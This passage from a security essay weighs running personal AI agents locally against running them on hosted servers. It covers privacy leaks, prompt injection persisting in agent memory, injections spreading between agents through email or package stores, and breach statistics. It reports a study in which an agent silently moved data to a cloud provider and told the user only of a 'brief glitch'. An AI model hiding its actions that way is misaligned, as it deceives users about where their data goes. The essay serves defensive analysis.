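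Attestation looks best in the bottom two rows, but data can also leak elsewhere. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes an agent arranging a business dinner. The agent reads the user's messages to learn who is free and who has an allergy, and then has to ask a search engine for a restaurant. An efficient agent might send thirty facts about the guests in one query, and the search company would then have those facts even if the private server worked perfectly.

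Green argues that the server's operator is only one of several possible adversaries. Others include strangers who write to the agent, the company that designs its instructions, and governments that could require it to report what it finds. A reader replied that, as far as they could gather, Apple's agents have no access to the public internet. This would prevent the leak to the search engine, but the reader couldn't explain how such an agent would book a table. An agent that pays invoices likewise has to contact the supplier.

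Anthropic warns that an injection saved to an agent's memory loads again each time the agent starts, so memory makes the "how long" column worse in every row.

### The case for running the agent locally

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, runs both the agent and its model on a laptop. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) writes that he is "deeply scared" that "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI" will reverse recent gains in privacy. This is the only placement in which no provider receives the prompts, so the bottom two rows of the table do not apply to them.

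Buterin doesn't trust the local agent either. Its commands usually run in a sandbox. A separate program lets it read email and Signal messages and send messages to Buterin without confirmation, but Buterin has to confirm any message to someone else. For payments, Buterin suggests letting the agent spend up to $100 a day without confirmation. The agent could then pay small invoices unattended, and a hijacked agent could lose at most $100 a day until someone noticed.

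The drawback of running the agent locally is a weaker model. Buterin's local model handles summaries and simple programs well, but it failed at a difficult piece of cryptographic code that Claude then wrote on the first attempt. Buterin concludes that local AI is "far from powerful enough" for many important tasks, and proposes sending those to remote models with the private details removed.

Other people want local storage even if the model runs elsewhere. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper about a personal agent, argues that keeping the agent's memory on the user's machine protects it from a central breach and removes the operator's incentive to make money from it, but concedes that "local storage is not the same as secure storage". Local storage makes the user responsible for protecting the data, which suits a technical user like Buterin better than someone who never installs updates.

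In a December 2025 post that MarketNews reproduces, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that OpenAI had been wrong to focus its early coding agents on cloud containers. He preferred the developer's own computer because it is already running, with its "context, data, secrets, configuration" in place. Having all this in place explains much of the appeal of local agents, but it is also why the first column of the table contains so much.

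A local agent can also switch to a remote server without notifying the user. In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three OpenClaw agents that controlled lights, switches and sensors in a home. In a ten-minute session, the messages and device commands stayed within the home network, while ten comparable calls to a cloud service sent about 65 kilobytes outside it. When the researchers then gave the agent on a phone more sensor data than its model could handle, the software passed the job to Anthropic's servers without notifying the user. The agent mentioned only a "brief glitch", and the researchers found the change by monitoring the network.

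The zero in that comparison covers only traffic between devices, since the home's agents used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The paper describes the phone's model as local but lists it as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google hosts, so the test may have shown a switch between companies. Either way, the user didn't know who was receiving the data.

### The case for running it on someone else's computer

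Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues for hosting coding agents. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) says that the best sandboxes "run on someone else's computer", because then the worst outcome is "someone else's computer getting owned." He wants to let agents work for long periods without asking permission, and thinks only a sandbox makes that safe. In an earlier post, he warns that an agent running on the user's own machine may delete things, leak files and passwords, or let an attacker use the computer to attack others.

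Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, explains why a laptop makes a poor sandbox. Most people do everything under one user account, and desktop systems offer no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager, the bank and a few key files. Alpert prefers cloud environments or virtual machines and suggests that companies give agents their own credentials, with fewer permissions than the employee who starts them.

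Anthropic's experience supports part of this. Claude runs code for the company's chat service in a temporary container on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic says the blast radius is minimal, "but so is the ceiling on what Claude can ...", because the container can't access the user's files and disappears after the session. Anthropic then has to protect its own systems and isolate customers from one another, which its security staff already know how to do.

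Willison's argument depends on the other computer holding little of value. Most of the code he gives to agents is open source, and he warns people with sensitive code to restrict network access as well, which he considers much harder than restricting file access. The invoice errand needs a mailbox and a supplier login wherever it runs. If the user stores those credentials in the cloud, the mailbox and supplier account are at risk along with the server. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of cloud-hosted agents, points out that an agent with inherited credentials and overly broad authority can act as an insider threat.

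Alpert's suggestion of separate credentials suits this task better. A company could give its agent a mailbox that receives only invoices and a supplier login with a spending limit, if the supplier offers one. But these restrictions would help just as much if the agent ran on a laptop.

### Whittaker's objection to both

In *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025), Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, says that an agent would need a user's Signal contacts and messages, and "that access is an attack vector". Signal's encryption protects messages on their way between phones, but it can't protect them from a program that reads them on the phone after decryption. Her argument is about agents on devices, but it doesn't favour servers.

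Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had predicted that an agent would do people's Christmas shopping by following family chats. According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, Whittaker said this would require, among other things, her credit card, browser, calendar, home address and the ability to message her siblings, and she called the result "a kind of a backdoor."

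Running that agent on the phone wouldn't satisfy her. TechCentral.ie reports her view that an agent this powerful would probably send data to cloud servers anyway. Tiwari and Whittaker add, in the summary of their talk *AI Agent, AI Spy*, that agents in an operating system are "ultimately controlled by the companies that develop these systems", even on a device the user owns.

Her objection is strongest against an assistant that reads everything in case it proves useful. The invoice errand needs only one email, one folder and one supplier account. The first placement makes such narrow access impossible, and none of the other four guarantees it.

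### A million laptops or one host

The arguments so far concern one user's secrets. For a large group of users, it also matters whether breaches happen separately or all at once.

Suppose a million people run agents on their own laptops, and each laptop has a 1% chance of being breached each year. An average of 10,000 users (1,000,000 × 0.01) will be exposed each year. If the breaches are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, so the number will fall between 9,900 and 10,100 in roughly two years out of three.

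If one host keeps everyone's secrets and also has a 1% yearly chance of a breach, the average is still 10,000 people exposed per year. But the host exposes nobody in 99 years out of 100, and a million people in the other.

An individual user faces the same 1% risk in both cases, but the difference matters to those who handle the aftermath. Banks can replace 10,000 cards over a year much more easily than a million in a week. But a provider that detects one huge breach can warn everyone and revoke many of the credentials, while the owners of 10,000 separately compromised laptops may never find out.

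The equal chances are only an assumption, and changing them can make either side look better:

| Yearly chance per laptop | Yearly chance for the host | Average exposed on laptops | Average exposed at the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3% | 0.5% | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The second row would be realistic if many owners postponed updates and installed questionable plug-ins, while the host had a good security team. The third would be realistic if the laptop owners were careful and the host attracted the most skilled thieves, since one successful attack there yields a million times as much. The earlier incidents don't show which row is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how many hosts and laptops escaped attack.

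A breach at a host doesn't have to expose every user. Railway's intruder reached variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces. If our imaginary host could limit every breach to 2% of its users, a year with a breach would expose 20,000 people, and the yearly average would fall to 200. Flaws in hosted services can also affect users one at a time. Willison (2026) describes a flaw, which OpenAI has since fixed, that let an attacker steal private data from ChatGPT users who opened a malicious link while signed in.

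The assumption that laptops are compromised independently is even less realistic. If all million laptops run the same agent, one flaw can expose many of them in the same week. Suppose half of the 1% risk comes from users' individual mistakes, and the other half from a 1% yearly chance that attackers exploit a shared flaw and reach half of all the laptops.

| Arrangement | 99 years in 100 | The other year | Average | Standard deviation |
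|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent laptops | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | 10,000 | About 100 |
| Laptops with a shared flaw | About 5,000 | About 500,000 | About 10,000 | About 50,000 |
| One host | 0 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | About 99,500 |

The average has barely changed, but the laptops now behave much more like the host. If *N* is the number of laptops, *p* the chance of a breach and *ρ* the correlation between any two laptops, the standard deviation is √(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)). This is 100 for independent laptops (*ρ* = 0) and 99,500 for the host (*ρ* = 1). Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it from 100 to about 10,000.

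Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made this argument about Windows in *CyberInsecurity*. They wrote that extra computers give no protection against a spreading attack if they all have the same vulnerabilities, and recommended using different kinds of software.

A small example has already occurred with local agents. Lemmer-Webber (2026) reports in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* that someone tampered with the package for Cline, a coding agent, so that it installed OpenClaw with full access. The altered package reached about 4,000 machines before anyone detected it, and Lemmer-Webber expects that many of the owners still don't know.

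Agents can also connect machines that share no flaw in their code. Willison quotes Green's warning about agents in separate sandboxes that changed each other's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages. Green points out that email or shared documents could carry such messages between personal agents. A hijacked invoice agent that can send mail could pass the injection to the supplier's agent, whether they run on laptops or on servers.

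If local agents use the same hosted model, a breach at the model's host also exposes prompts from all of them. Prompts from a million laptops can therefore be as concentrated as prompts from a million cloud accounts.

### Where the cases agree and where they differ

In many of the cases, the attack used something the system had approved. The applets' home server could forward email, McLain's ActiveX control had a valid signature, and forged requests between websites carried a real session cookie. Files left Cowork through an approved address, ShadowLeak used an ordinary tool for opening pages, and the Drift thieves had working tokens. Husain and Nguyen's photo program kept private data while passing every attestation check. Each system checked a name, a signature, a destination or a credential, none of which shows what the user wants.

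Other failures were ordinary bugs, such as the flaw in Java's class loader, OpenClaw's missing permission checks and the faulty startup program in PCC. Engineers can often fix such bugs without removing anything the user needs. Approved channels are harder to repair, because the user needs them too. Anthropic managed to fix Cowork's approved address, but Trail of Bits' rule for counting origins would prevent an agent from doing the invoice errand as a single task.

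The cases differ most in whether the victims had logs to examine afterwards, as in the Drift breach, and whether one company could fix the flaw for everyone, as with ShadowLeak. The size of the loss also varied, from one employee's credentials in Anthropic's phishing test to data from potentially hundreds of organisations in the Drift breach.

Models that better resist prompt injection would make cross-site thefts through browser agents rarer, but they wouldn't have stopped the Drift and Context AI thieves, who stole tokens from a server.
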